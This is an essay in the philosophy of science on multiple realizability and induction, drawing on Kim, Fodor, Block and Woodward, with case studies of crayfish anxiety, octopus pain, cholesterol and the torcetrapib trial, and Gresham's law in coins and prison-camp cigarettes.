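The assumption about particular pains needs some defense. Suppose a man steps on a nail and the pain makes him limp. Signals from his nervous system to his leg muscles account for the limp. If the pain had a further power of its own, part of what happened to his leg would have a cause that no physical theory could explain. Kim thinks no serious physicalist would accept that. Fodor could not easily accept it either, since he holds that every particular pain is a physical event.

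If human pains and Martian pains have realizers with different causal powers, the pains have different causal powers too, and so they belong to different kinds. Pain in general splits into as many kinds as it has realizers. Kim concludes that psychology cannot be a single science with a single subject matter. He connects this to induction by observing that causal powers involve laws and that laws are projectible regularities, though he admits that he has not worked out the connection in detail.

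### Local reduction

Kim does not put psychology on a level with astrology, because psychological states have physical realizers that can explain them. He thinks scientists can give the explanation separately for each species or type of structure, which is what he calls local reduction. Take the law about anxiety. Let N be the brain state that realizes pain in human beings, and let A be the one that realizes anxiety. A local reduction of the law then needs three statements:

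- A human being is in pain if and only if his or her brain is in state N.
- A human being is anxious if and only if his or her brain is in state A.
- By the laws of neurophysiology, episodes of N at random intervals bring about A.

Together they imply that random pains make human beings anxious. The statements about pain and anxiety are bridge laws like the ones Fodor asked for, except that they apply only to human beings. A Martian who is in pain without being in state N is therefore no exception to them. Martian scientists would need their own bridge laws. If random pains made Martians anxious too, the law would have a different explanation on Mars than on Earth.

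Block had asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share the pattern of causes and effects by which we define pain, and that a functionalist can offer no further answer. He is willing to say that "pain" expresses a concept without picking out a property, and he compares it to "table". Tables exist and people can recognize them, but there are no laws about tables as such. On his view, there can still be laws about human pain.

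The problem with this view is that nothing determines how local a reduction has to be. Brains vary within a species, and a single brain changes as its owner grows up or recovers from an injury. Ned Block says that the neural mechanisms for reading, for example, differ from one person to another. If the mechanisms of pain differ in the same way, human pain is no better a kind than pain in general, and we have to narrow the kind to the pain of one person, or of one person at one time. Block calls the last of these "Ned-pain-now", and it is too narrow to support induction. Suppose Ned takes ibuprofen for a headache on Monday and it works. If Tuesday's headache has a different realizer, Monday's success gives him no reason to expect ibuprofen to work again.

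Kim acknowledges the difficulty and replies that people are probably alike enough for a science of human psychology, though he calls this a fortunate fact that could have been otherwise. He thinks that if people differed hugely, studying each person's brain might not be worthwhile, but each person's psychology would still depend on their neurobiology.

His position is consistent, but it makes the reach of every psychological generalization depend on how different two brains must be to count as different realizers. No two brains are exactly alike. If every difference counts, nobody can generalize about pain from one patient to the next, yet doctors do this successfully every day. If only some differences count, we have to know which ones, and that depends on what we are predicting. For example, two people might differ in exactly which cells respond to a burn. That difference could matter a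 great deal to a neurosurgeon but not at all to a nurse deciding whether to offer a painkiller.

### Causal powers described more abstractly

In *Emergence Unscathed*, a short reply from 1993, McClamrock objects to the step in which Kim puts pains with different realizers into different kinds. The step could mean that at least one way of sorting things by their causal powers separates human pains from Martian ones. This is true, since a complete physical description of each would separate them, but it is too weak for Kim's argument. Kim needs the claim that every way of sorting things by their causal powers separates them. His assumptions do not support that claim, because a scientist can sort things by some of their causal powers and ignore the rest.

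Astronomers do this with orbiting bodies. They classify a body by its mass, position and motion, and ignore what it is made of and whether anything lives on it. A rocky planet and an icy one differ in many causal powers but can belong to the same kind for the purpose of calculating orbits. Nobody has to suppose that a planet's mass acts over and above its rock or ice.

McClamrock's example of a variable in a computer program also bears on shrinking kinds. A variable is a named item whose value the program stores and updates. While the program runs, the machine may move the variable to another memory location, shift it to disk, or compress it. Its physical realizer can therefore change repeatedly, and the successive realizers may share no physical property that the realizers of other variables lack. If every new realizer made a new kind, the programmer would have the same problem as Ned with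 his headaches. In practice she can test how the variable behaves on Monday and rely on the result on Tuesday, because engineers designed the machine so that these changes don't affect the program.

The examples show that Kim's conclusion does not follow from his principles, but they leave open whether pain is anything like mass or a program variable. An astronomer can calculate a great deal from any planet's mass. Human pain and Martian pain might share only the causes and effects by which we define pain, and then grouping them together would teach us nothing new about either. McClamrock says that the burden of proof is on Kim, which seems fair as a point about the argument. But anyone who wants to predict how a Martian will react needs a reason to think that the two pains share something more.

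### What nature allows and what selection favors

Block offers such a reason in his "Disney Principle", which holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. The name comes from Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk, though nothing with the structure of a real teacup could do either. The limits are loose for simple functions. An "and" gate, which gives an output only when it receives both of its inputs, can be made of electronic parts or of cats, mice and cheese. There may be very few ways to make something that thinks. Block guesses that nothing wholly liquid or gaseous could think, and that there may be only two workable designs for a thinker, one that follows explicit rules and one that learns by adjusting the connections in a network. Whatever the limits are, everything that satisfies them is alike in that respect, so the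 realizers of pain are unlikely to be as mixed as Kim assumes.

Selection, learning and deliberate design all work within these limits, but by themselves they tend to produce rather shallow similarities. Pens don't dissolve in their own ink, whatever they are made of, but there are no deep laws of pens. Natural selection favors creatures that do a job well, and how they do it matters only through the results. Block expects deeper similarities where a job is so hard that only a few mechanisms can do it, since evolution then has to arrive at one of them.

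He applies this to Kim's law. If selection established a link between pains at random intervals and anxiety in our ancestors, there is some reason to expect the link in other evolved creatures that are capable of both. And if there are only a few ways to build a creature that feels pain, we shouldn't be surprised to find the link in Martians.

Block warns his readers not to rely much on such reasoning, because adaptive stories are easy to invent. In his example, pain distracts people, and selection might favor that because a creature that attends to a pain is more likely to remove its cause. But someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to think about the bear. People also shift their limbs all day in response to slight discomfort without paying attention to it, so pain can apparently serve part of its function without distracting anyone. Both stories are plausible,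 but they lead to different predictions about whether pain would distract another kind of creature. Some traits may not be adaptations at all. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called a feature that arises as a by-product of something else a "spandrel", after the tapering spaces left when builders set a dome on a square base. Block thinks we do not know which regularities in human mental life selection favored and which are spandrels.

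It is also easy to argue either that anxiety helps an animal or harms it. An animal that becomes wary after unpredictable injuries may avoid further injury, but it may also go hungry because it stays in its burrow.

The Disney Principle would avoid this problem. If only a few mechanisms can produce pain, creatures with the same mechanism will share its by-products as well as its benefits, and we don't need to know which are which. But as Block admits, we don't know how strict the limits are, so we don't know how far Kim is wrong. The guess that thinkers cannot be made of gas, for example, doesn't help us much to work out what makes a Martian anxious.

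### Old toothaches and missing hands

Block's next distinction is more useful, because it separates predictions that have some chance of carrying over to a new realizer from predictions that have very little. He calls the properties that arise from selection, learning or design within nature's limits "D properties", for "design" and "Disney". This report calls them design properties. Realization properties come from the peculiarities of a particular realizer.

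Stimulating the lining of the nose can revive an old dental pain. This realization property became known in the Second World War, when some pilots of unpressurized planes reported toothaches. Their sinuses expanded in flight, and U.S. Air Force dentists connected the toothaches with earlier dental work done without a local anesthetic. Selection can hardly have favored this property among hunter-gatherers, who did not have dental work or fly.

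People who have lost a hand may feel a touch on the missing hand when something touches their cheek. The fingers match areas of the cheek so closely that one can draw the hand there. Block's explanation is that the parts of the cortex that receive signals from the hand and the cheek happen to be next to each other, so when signals from the hand stop, signals from the cheek spread into the vacant area.

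Kim is right to be cautious about properties like these. Studying a thousand amputees would teach us very little about what a Martian feels after losing a hand, because the effect depends on a map in the human cortex that the Martian may not have. Block puts the probability that the Martian would feel the same thing above zero, since there may be only a few ways to build a creature that feels pain. He also makes an exception for creatures that inherited the property from an ancestor they share with us.

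For Block, whether pain is a kind depends on what we want to predict. Pain can be a good kind for predicting design properties and a poor one for predicting realization properties, and both come in degrees. He also suggests that we should stop treating projectible kinds and causally efficacious kinds as the same thing, which bears on the argument from causal powers. Pen makers regularly combine a long thin body, a point and a supply of ink, so we can predict what the next pen will be like from those we have examined, without supposing that being a pen gives an object any causal powers beyond those of its plastic and metal. If pain is similar, Kim could be right that pain in general has no causal powers of its own, and psychologists could still generalize about it from one species to another.

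### Shocked crayfish

Whether they can do so is partly an empirical question, and biologists have tested something close to Kim's law on animals only distantly related to humans. Fossat et al. (2014), in *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*, built a plus-shaped underwater maze with two dark arms and two lit ones. They put each crayfish in the middle and recorded its movements for ten minutes. The 55 undisturbed crayfish explored the whole maze but mildly preferred the dark, spending on average 43 percent of their time in the dark arms and 35.7 percent in the lit ones.

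The researchers exposed other crayfish to repeated electric fields that made them flip their tails, which is how a crayfish escapes. In the maze, these animals rarely entered the lit arms and soon left when they did. The avoidance increased with the length of the treatment up to about half an hour. It lasted for at least 30 minutes after the shocks stopped and disappeared within 90 minutes. Fossat et al. compare this state to anxiety rather than fear, because fear is a response to a present danger and these crayfish stayed wary in a new place where nothing was shocking them. Rats and mice behave in much the same way in a similar maze after electric shocks, and they too often stop at the entrance to an exposed arm and turn back.

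The shocked crayfish had raised levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger, in their brains. Unshocked crayfish also avoided the light when the researchers injected them with serotonin. Drugs that block serotonin prevented the avoidance when given before the shocks. Chlordiazepoxide, which doctors prescribe for anxiety in people, restored the time that shocked crayfish spent in the lit arms. It had no significant effect on that time in unshocked crayfish, and it did not prevent the rise in blood sugar that stress produces. So it seems to have reduced the crayfish's wariness without making them fonder of light in general or eliminating their whole reaction to stress.

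Later work extends the behavioral result to other species. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment on amphipods, which are small shrimp-like crustaceans. After three two-second shocks at five-minute intervals, they used a dark refuge more than unshocked amphipods did, and more shocks increased this use. According to *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior*, a 2020 review, stressed fruit flies also behave in ways that resemble anxiety in rodents, and a benzodiazepine, a drug from the same family as chlordiazepoxide, reduces this behavior. *Anxiety-like behaviour increases safety from fish predation in an amphipod crustacea* gives some support to one of the adaptive explanations that are easy to invent. It reports that the anxiety-like state, when induced with shocks, helps protect the animals from fish.

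These experiments test a claim close to Kim's law, but his law is about pains at random intervals. Random pains are presumably so unnerving for people partly because they can't tell when the next one is coming. The amphipods received their shocks on a regular schedule, and the diagram of the crayfish procedure appears to show a burst every five seconds. Testing the law as Kim words it would require giving one group shocks at random and another group the same number on a regular schedule. The tail flips also don't prove that the crayfish felt pain, since a reflex could produce them.

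Even so, a prediction from rodents that shocked crayfish would hide from the light would have been right. Predictions about chemistry have had more mixed results. *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin*, a 2024 study of swimming crabs, reports that extra serotonin made the larvae avoid the center of an open space, which fits the crayfish results. But in *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness*, a study of 107 shore crabs, fluoxetine (Prozac) made crabs hide less. Untreated crabs spent about 200 seconds in the dark zone, while crabs on the higher dose spent about 132 and no longer preferred it. One might have expected the drug to make them hide more, because it slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Fossat et al. acknowledge that the relationship between serotonin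 and anxiety is complicated in vertebrates too, and that many studies contradict the simple view that serotonin promotes anxiety.

The success of chlordiazepoxide may help Kim more than Fodor. In vertebrates the drug acts on GABA receptors, as diazepam does, and crustaceans also have GABA receptors that respond to benzodiazepines. Hiding from predators does not require this particular receptor, so the reason to expect the drug to work in crayfish would be common ancestry rather than selection for hiding alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 30 systems of neuropeptides, another group of chemical messengers, go back to the last common ancestor of protostomes, the branch of the animal kingdom that includes crayfish, and deuterostomes, the branch that includes humans. If crayfish and humans also inherited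 the receptors on which the drug acts, the prediction from humans to crayfish was at least partly an induction within a realizer. Kim could accept all the crayfish results, because his local reductions apply to types of structure, and one type of structure may occur in many species.

### Acid and octopuses

Octopuses are a harder case. They are also protostomes, but their complex nervous systems evolved independently of ours. Their arms do much of the processing, though the brain still matters. *Designing Brains for Pain*, a 2018 paper, describes experiments in which octopuses learned to push away an object that had been paired with an electric shock, but could no longer learn this after researchers removed the part of the brain above the esophagus.

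Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, looked for evidence that pain in octopuses is a lasting unpleasant state and not just a reflex. She let each octopus choose between a spotted chamber and a striped one and noted which it preferred. The next day she injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and confined the animal to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When the octopuses could choose again several hours later, the eight given acid avoided the chamber they had preferred. Seven given only salt water showed no change.

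In a further experiment, Crook confined octopuses to their preferred chamber after the acid, then injected lidocaine, a local anesthetic, at the same spot and moved them to the chamber they had liked less. They later strongly preferred the second chamber. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses given salt water instead of acid, so the drug was apparently not pleasant in itself. Biologists accept such a preference as good evidence of lasting pain in mammals, because an animal can seek pain relief only if it is in pain.

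This evidence does not clearly separate relief from avoidance. The octopuses that received acid had also just spent 20 minutes with it in their favorite chamber, and the first experiment showed that this is enough to make them avoid that chamber. In a box with two end chambers, avoiding one looks much like preferring the other. A group that received acid and then salt water would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the design did not include one. Sinmez and colleagues caution more generally that avoidance can come from fear, from learning or from the detection of damage without any feeling of pain.

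Even if we accept that the octopuses were in pain, most of these observations are weak tests of whether pain supports induction. If we count a state as pain partly because animals avoid places where they had it, we learn little by predicting that avoidance, just as we learn little by predicting that a new design of mousetrap will catch mice.

Two of Crook's other observations go beyond the definition. She recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain and found that a single injection of acid kept them firing for more than half an hour, until lidocaine silenced them. Damaged tissue also causes prolonged firing in mammals, so a prediction based on mammals would have been correct. The octopuses also groomed the injected spot with their beaks for the whole 20 minutes and stripped off a small patch of skin. Other animals also groom the affected place. *Effects of Acetic Acid and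 Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, from 2024, describes earlier studies in which trout rubbed their lips after an injection of acid and prawns groomed an antenna that had acid on it. Painkillers reduced both responses. Stripping the skin seems to be peculiar to octopuses. Crook suggests that it evolved to let out venom after a sting, which is the sort of story that Block warns about. It may be true, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

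She also points out that octopuses are a problem for a well-known adaptive explanation of lasting pain. On that explanation, such pain is useful mainly in social species, because it keeps an injured animal resting while others in its group help it. Octopuses live alone, have short lives, and need to keep feeding, so anyone relying on the explanation would have predicted that they don't have lasting pain.

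The agreement among mammals, fish, crustaceans and octopuses is weaker evidence about how a Martian would behave than the number of species suggests. These animals all inherited nerve cells and many of the same chemical messengers from common ancestors, and a Martian would have inherited neither. Evidence from crayfish therefore gives us no good reason to think that chlordiazepoxide would calm an anxious Martian. It gives us slightly more reason to expect a Martian to stay under cover for a while after a series of shocks, provided that Martians also evolved where one injury often meant another was coming.

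## Total cholesterol, whose effect depends on its make-up

Cholesterol travels in the blood in several forms. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol contributes to the plaque that narrows arteries, and most doctors have thought that high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol helps clear LDL from the arteries. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of the two. (It also includes a third form, VLDL, which doesn't affect the argument.) One person's total of 200 milligrams per deciliter of blood may consist of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, and another's of 120 LDL and 80 HDL. Each mixture is a realizer of that total.

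Medical researchers once believed that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), they tested this by assigning patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some experiments indicated that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others indicated that it reduced it, probably because the diets changed LDL and HDL in different proportions. Kim argued that a mixed kind has no unified causal powers, and total cholesterol is a case where we can express this in numbers.

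### Raising the total by 20

Suppose that a person's risk of heart disease, in percentage points, depends on LDL and HDL as follows. The numbers are invented.

change in risk = 0.2 × (change in LDL) − 0.4 × (change in HDL)

Diets that raise total cholesterol by 20 can have different effects on risk. If the whole rise is in LDL, the risk rises by 4 points. If it is all in HDL, the risk falls by 8 points, and if it is split equally between the two, the risk falls by 2 points. The effect can also lie outside the range from +4 to −8, because LDL and HDL can move in opposite directions. A diet that raises LDL by 30 and lowers HDL by 10 adds 10 points of risk.

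So we can't say what raising total cholesterol by 20 does to the risk until someone specifies how it is raised. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when choosing a value for the variable does not settle the values of the underlying causes. The total in the example rises by exactly 20 every time, so the ambiguity does not come from imprecise measurement.

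Statisticians usually define the effect of a treatment A on an outcome Y as the expected change in Y when somebody raises A by one unit:

E[Y | do(A = a + 1)] − E[Y | do(A = a)].

Here "do" means that somebody sets the value of A rather than observing it. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that this expression is not well defined when A is an aggregate, because a one-unit rise in A may involve a rise of more or less than one unit in any of its components.

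Nobody can avoid the problem by changing the total alone, because the total can't change if LDL, HDL and VLDL all keep the levels that their own causes give them. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows formally that setting the total to a higher value contradicts the rest of the model unless we disconnect at least one of the parts from its usual causes. The instruction "raise the total by 20" doesn't specify which part to disconnect.

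### Woodward's test

The philosopher of science James Woodward holds that X causes Y when some intervention that changes X would also change Y in a regular way. In *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), he used this account to reply to arguments like Kim's. He argues that a multiply realized variable can be a proper cause of an effect when changing the variable has the same effect however the change is realized, a condition he calls realization independence.

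To state the test precisely, let U be the higher-level variable, u one of its values, E the effect, and l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on the lower-level states that realize u. Setting U to u has a realization-independent effect on E if

Pr(E | do(l₁)) = Pr(E | do(l₂)) = Pr(E | do(l₃)) = …

for every realizer of u. The probabilities need not be 0 or 1, but they have to be the same for each realizer. U must also make a difference to E, so at least one other value of U has to give E a different probability. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, uses the temperature of a gas as an example. Countless arrangements of molecules realize the same temperature, and, for a given volume, practically all of them produce the same pressure. Total cholesterol fails the test in the invented example because the mixtures that realize a given total lead to different risks.

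Woodward's example from psychology is research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded nerve cells that encode an intention to reach for something. They hoped such recordings would let paralyzed people control artificial limbs. A person may form the same intention on two occasions with somewhat different patterns of firing. If each pattern leads to the same reach, the intention passes the test, and an engineer should connect the artificial limb so that it responds to any of these patterns. A limb connected to only one exact pattern would often fail to move when the person wanted it to.

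Kim could point out that the patterns have different causal powers, since a sensitive enough instrument could distinguish them. Woodward can accept this, because the test requires only that they have the same effect on the reach. He claims that we lose nothing by mentioning only the intention, so he does not need to claim that an explanation in terms of nerve cells would be worse.

The same test can support Kim. Woodward considers the possibility that several separate brain systems realize fear, and that each leads to different behavior. If so, fear in general would be like total cholesterol. To predict what a frightened animal will do, a psychologist would have to find out which system was active. Kim drew his conclusion about psychology from a general principle about kinds. For Woodward, whether a psychological kind supports induction may differ between fear and an intention to reach, and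 researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Which effect, and how nearly

A variable can pass the test for one effect and fail it for another. Spirtes and Scheines invented an example in which the probability of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. It is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. A medium total can come from high HDL with low LDL or from low HDL with high LDL, but the probability of heart disease is 0.3 either way. HDL also affects a second disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but not on the second disease. A real case is the temperature of a gas, which is enough to explain the pressure in a container of known size but not the gas's specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. Woodward says that explaining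 specific heat requires quantum mechanics.

For a sum like total cholesterol we can state exactly when it passes. Suppose that some effect changes by *a* for each unit of LDL and by *b* for each unit of HDL, and that HDL makes up a share *h* of a 20-unit rise in the total. The effect then changes by

20a + 20(b − a)h.

The change in risk is the same for every mixture only if *a* equals *b*, so that *h* drops out. With the earlier values of 0.2 and −0.4, the change is 4 − 12*h*, which depends heavily on *h*. If HDL instead raised the risk by 0.19 points per unit, the change would be between 3.8 and 4 points for any *h* from 0 to 1. Total cholesterol would still strictly fail the test, but the variation would be too small to matter to most doctors.

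Woodward allows for such cases by letting the requirement come in degrees. We might require only that almost all realizers have the same effect, that the differences between their effects be small, or that the realizers most likely to occur have the same effect. He notes that relaxing the requirement brings back some ambiguity.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on which realizers occur in practice. Suppose doctors raise total cholesterol only with diets in which HDL accounts for 5 to 15 percent of the rise. In the original example, a 20-unit rise then adds between 2.2 and 3.4 points of risk, so a doctor could reasonably plan on about 3. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) gives a mathematical measure of the error we make when we replace LDL and HDL with their total. The error is lower if we allow only diets that resemble one another in their effects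 on LDL and HDL than if we allow any diet.

### What to hold fixed

Some philosophers object that, by Woodward's own account of causation, no multiply realized variable could be a cause. To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter changes X and holds the other causes of Y fixed. LDL and HDL are among the other causes of heart disease, and if she holds both fixed, she can't change total cholesterol, so she could never find that it has an effect. The same reasoning would rule out temperature as a cause of a gas's pressure, because nobody can change the temperature while every molecule keeps the same speed. Yet temperature passes the test of realization independence. The reasoning would also apply to pain, because nobody can change pain while holding the state of the brain fixed.

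Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the critics are wrong about what to hold fixed. We hold things fixed to avoid confusing the effect of X with the effect of something else that changed at the same time. In a diet experiment, it makes sense to hold smoking constant because patients might change their diet and their smoking together. But LDL and HDL are what the total consists of, so a change in them is not a separate event that could mislead the experimenter about the total. This seems right, because we can't learn whether the total, or the temperature, makes a difference from a demand that no possible experiment could meet.

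Woodward later turned this reply into a condition called independent fixability, which requires that the variables in a causal model be able to take their values independently of one another. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that this condition is a problem for functional kinds, because they are defined partly by their effects and so are not distinct enough from those effects to cause them. On this view, being a mousetrap doesn't cause an object to be able to catch mice, since nothing could be a mousetrap without that ability. Rellihan thinks that functional properties also fail the test of realization independence, which would support Kim. But the argument about definitions does little to undermine induction, because the predictions worth making concern effects outside the definition.

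### Why the total can still predict

Total cholesterol can be a useful predictor even though it has no single effect. In another of Spirtes and Scheines's invented examples, HDL and LDL are each either high or low, and the probability of heart disease depends on both:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
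| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In their population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, and neither affects the other. It follows that 12 percent of people have a medium total because of high HDL, and 32 percent because of high LDL. Among people with a medium total, the proportion with heart disease is therefore

(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / (0.12 + 0.32) ≈ 0.61.

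A doctor who knows only that a patient's total cholesterol is medium can put the probability of the disease at 61 percent, even if she has never heard of LDL or HDL. If she does this for many patients, she will be right about how many have the disease as long as about three-quarters of the people with a medium total have high LDL.

Now suppose she moves to a country where 60 percent of people have high HDL and 20 percent have high LDL. Most people there with a medium total have it because of high HDL, and by the same calculation only 20 percent of those with a medium total have heart disease. Her old figure of 61 percent is about three times the actual rate there, although no one's body works any differently. The mousetrap tester who had tried only spring traps would be in the same position if glue traps took over the market.

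Deliberately changing the total is even riskier, because whoever does it also chooses the mixture, perhaps without knowing it. In the first population, 40 percent of people with a low total have heart disease, compared with 61 percent of those with a medium one, so raising a low total to medium looks harmful. But a drug that raised the total through HDL would cut the probability of heart disease from 40 percent to 10 percent, while one that raised it through LDL would double the probability to 80 percent. Spirtes and Scheines add that a randomized trial would not reveal the problem. Researchers who tested only the first drug would get a clear result, with no sign in their data that it depended on how the drug raised the total.

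They discuss better ways to answer what a medium total does. One can give all the possible results, here 10 or 80 percent, assign probabilities to the different mixtures and calculate from those, or answer "can't tell".

### Torcetrapib

Replacing total cholesterol with its parts can cause similar trouble. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reported that low HDL remained a risk factor for heart attacks and similar events even in patients whose LDL was already low because they took statins. In theory, raising their HDL should have helped.

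The drug torcetrapib blocks a protein called CETP. According to Barter (2009), in *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management*, CETP normally moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so blocking it raises HDL and lowers LDL, and blocking it in rabbits slowed the build-up of deposits in their arteries. Imaging studies in people showed no such benefit.

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report a much larger trial, ILLUMINATE. They randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to take the statin atorvastatin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1 percent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 percent in the torcetrapib group. Going by cholesterol alone, that group should have done better than the other.

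The rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was 25 percent higher in the torcetrapib group than in the comparison group (a hazard ratio of 1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.44). The rate of death from any cause was 58 percent higher (1.58, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.19). The researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but the trial ended in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

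Torcetrapib also had effects unrelated to its purpose. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimeters of mercury, lowered potassium in the blood, and raised sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. The rise in blood pressure does not seem to explain the deaths, since the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with a larger rise in systolic pressure had lower mortality than those with a smaller one. The risk of death was higher in patients whose potassium fell, or whose bicarbonate rose, by more than the median. The researchers found this by analyzing the data afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. They concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

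At least three explanations fit the results. Torcetrapib's other effects may have outweighed a real benefit from higher HDL. Blocking CETP may itself be harmful. In that case, raising HDL this way would have different effects from having high HDL for other reasons, and "raise HDL" would be as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol". Or high HDL may only accompany whatever protects people, so raising it doesn't help them. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the patients who took torcetrapib got the higher HDL, the blocked CETP and the extra aldosterone all at once.

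## Gresham's law in coins and in prison-camp cigarettes

LDL and HDL, the two main parts of total cholesterol, act on the heart differently, so the total is a poor guide to treatment. The various forms of money are physically much less alike than LDL and HDL, yet Fodor chose a law about money, Gresham's law, as his example of what the special sciences can discover. The popular version is "bad money drives out good". The law is named after Thomas Gresham, an English merchant who told Elizabeth I in 1558 that her country's gold had gone abroad because her father had reduced the precious metal in its coins.

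Fodor thinks physicists could not restate this law because payments have no interesting physical description in common. The same physical act also doesn't always count as a payment. A signature can pay a bill when it is on a check, for example, but not when it is in an autograph book. Fodor allows that an "immortal econophysicist" who had seen all of history might find a physical description that fitted every payment and nothing else, but she could confirm it only by going through the payments one by one.

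The popular version omits the conditions under which the law holds. Mundell (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, states the main one in a heading, "Cheap Drives Out Dear If They Exchange for the Same Price". Two kinds of money must circulate together at a fixed rate, and at that rate one must be worth more than the other for some purpose besides payment, such as melting or export. People then pay with the less valuable money and keep the other, which becomes scarce.

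### A heavy coin and a light one

Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau (2005), in *The Tale of Gresham's Law*, explain the mechanism with two silver coins, one of which contains 90 percent as much silver as the other. Suppose the heavy coin contains 10 grams and the light one 9, and the law requires shops to accept either as one dollar. A woman with 90 heavy coins can buy 90 dollars' worth of goods. If she melts them, the mint can turn the 900 grams of silver into 100 light coins, and she can buy 100 dollars' worth.

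More generally, let *m* be the number of light coins that the material in one heavy coin will make, *f* the fraction lost to the cost of converting it, and *e* the number of light coins that a heavy coin is worth in a shop. Melting pays when

m(1 − f) > e.

In the example, *m* is 10/9, or about 1.11. The legal rule sets *e* at 1, so melting pays as long as the mint keeps less than 10 percent of the silver. If shops could price the coins freely, *e* would also be about 1.11, and melting would never pay. A mint fee above 10 percent would stop people from melting heavy coins, but it wouldn't bring them back into circulation. Anyone with both kinds would still spend the light one and keep the heavy one for a silversmith, or for a foreign merchant who valued coins by weight.

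The material affects *m* and *f*, but the reasoning is the same for any material. So we have some reason to expect the same behavior with a kind of money nobody has studied, provided something keeps *e* below what the material is worth.

### Cigarettes as money

Radford (1945), in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, described such a case in the economy of the camps in Italy and Germany where he had been held during the Second World War. The prisoners received roughly equal shares of food parcels and cigarettes from the Red Cross and traded what they didn't want. Within a month or so they were quoting prices in cigarettes, and even nonsmokers accepted cigarettes to buy something else later.

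Smokers preferred some brands to others, but sellers accepted every cigarette at the same value. Prisoners therefore paid with the poorer brands, and the camp shop rarely saw the popular ones. At one time the Red Cross issued pipe tobacco as a substitute, with an ounce counting as 25 cigarettes. An ounce made 30 hand-rolled cigarettes, and for a time these passed at the same value as machine-made ones. Prisoners began to break up their machine-made cigarettes and re-roll the tobacco. If a machine-made cigarette held about a twenty-fifth of an ounce, *m* was about 1.2 while *e* was 1, and re-rolling took only a few minutes. Machine-made cigarettes almost disappeared from the market.

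Someone who knew only about coins could have predicted this by a successful induction across realizers, even though silver and tobacco have nothing relevant in common as substances. The common cause is in the people who use the money, just as it was in the mice for the mousetraps along a wall. If two things buy the same goods and one is worth more to keep, people spend the other.

Kim could fairly reply that the traders in both cases were human, so the evidence covers several kinds of money but only one kind of trader. But the reasoning behind Gresham's law requires only that a trader, human or Martian, can tell the two monies apart, wants more rather than less, and can get away with paying in the worse one.

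Other predictions based on coins would have failed in the camp, because prisoners used up their money by smoking it, and few people destroy gold coins. Whenever deliveries stopped, cigarettes grew scarce and prices fell, and when several hundred thousand arrived within a fortnight, prices soared. Radford says that metal money has the same weakness to a far smaller extent. The instability was mostly a realization property in Block's sense, because it depended on the money being good to smoke.

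The camp also had a paper currency, the Bully Mark, which the shop and the camp restaurant issued against stocks of food. It was worth one cigarette at first, and both circulated freely. In August 1944 supplies of food parcels and cigarettes were halved, and people no longer wanted to exchange cigarettes for paper that they could spend only on snacks and unpopular foods. The mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then further, until nobody would take it outside the restaurant. This time the better money drove out the worse, although hand-rolled cigarettes had replaced machine-made ones in the same camp. Nothing kept the mark's value equal to a cigarette's, and sellers were free to refuse it.

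### Where the better money stayed in use

Economists have found many similar reversals in the history of coins. Florence began minting the gold florin in 1252. According to Dutu and colleagues, the city never tried to impose an unrealistic value on it, merchants priced it more or less as they liked, and it stayed in circulation. Selgin's *Gresham's Law* gives the example of private mints that made gold coins in California after the gold rush. Nobody had to accept these coins, and the mints with the best coins prospered while less reputable ones failed.

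The economists Rolnick and Weber concluded from such exceptions that the claim does not deserve to be called a law (*Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, 1983; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1986). One of their cases comes from the American Civil War, when the federal government issued paper dollars known as greenbacks. In California, gold remained the standard money, and greenbacks circulated beside it at a discount.

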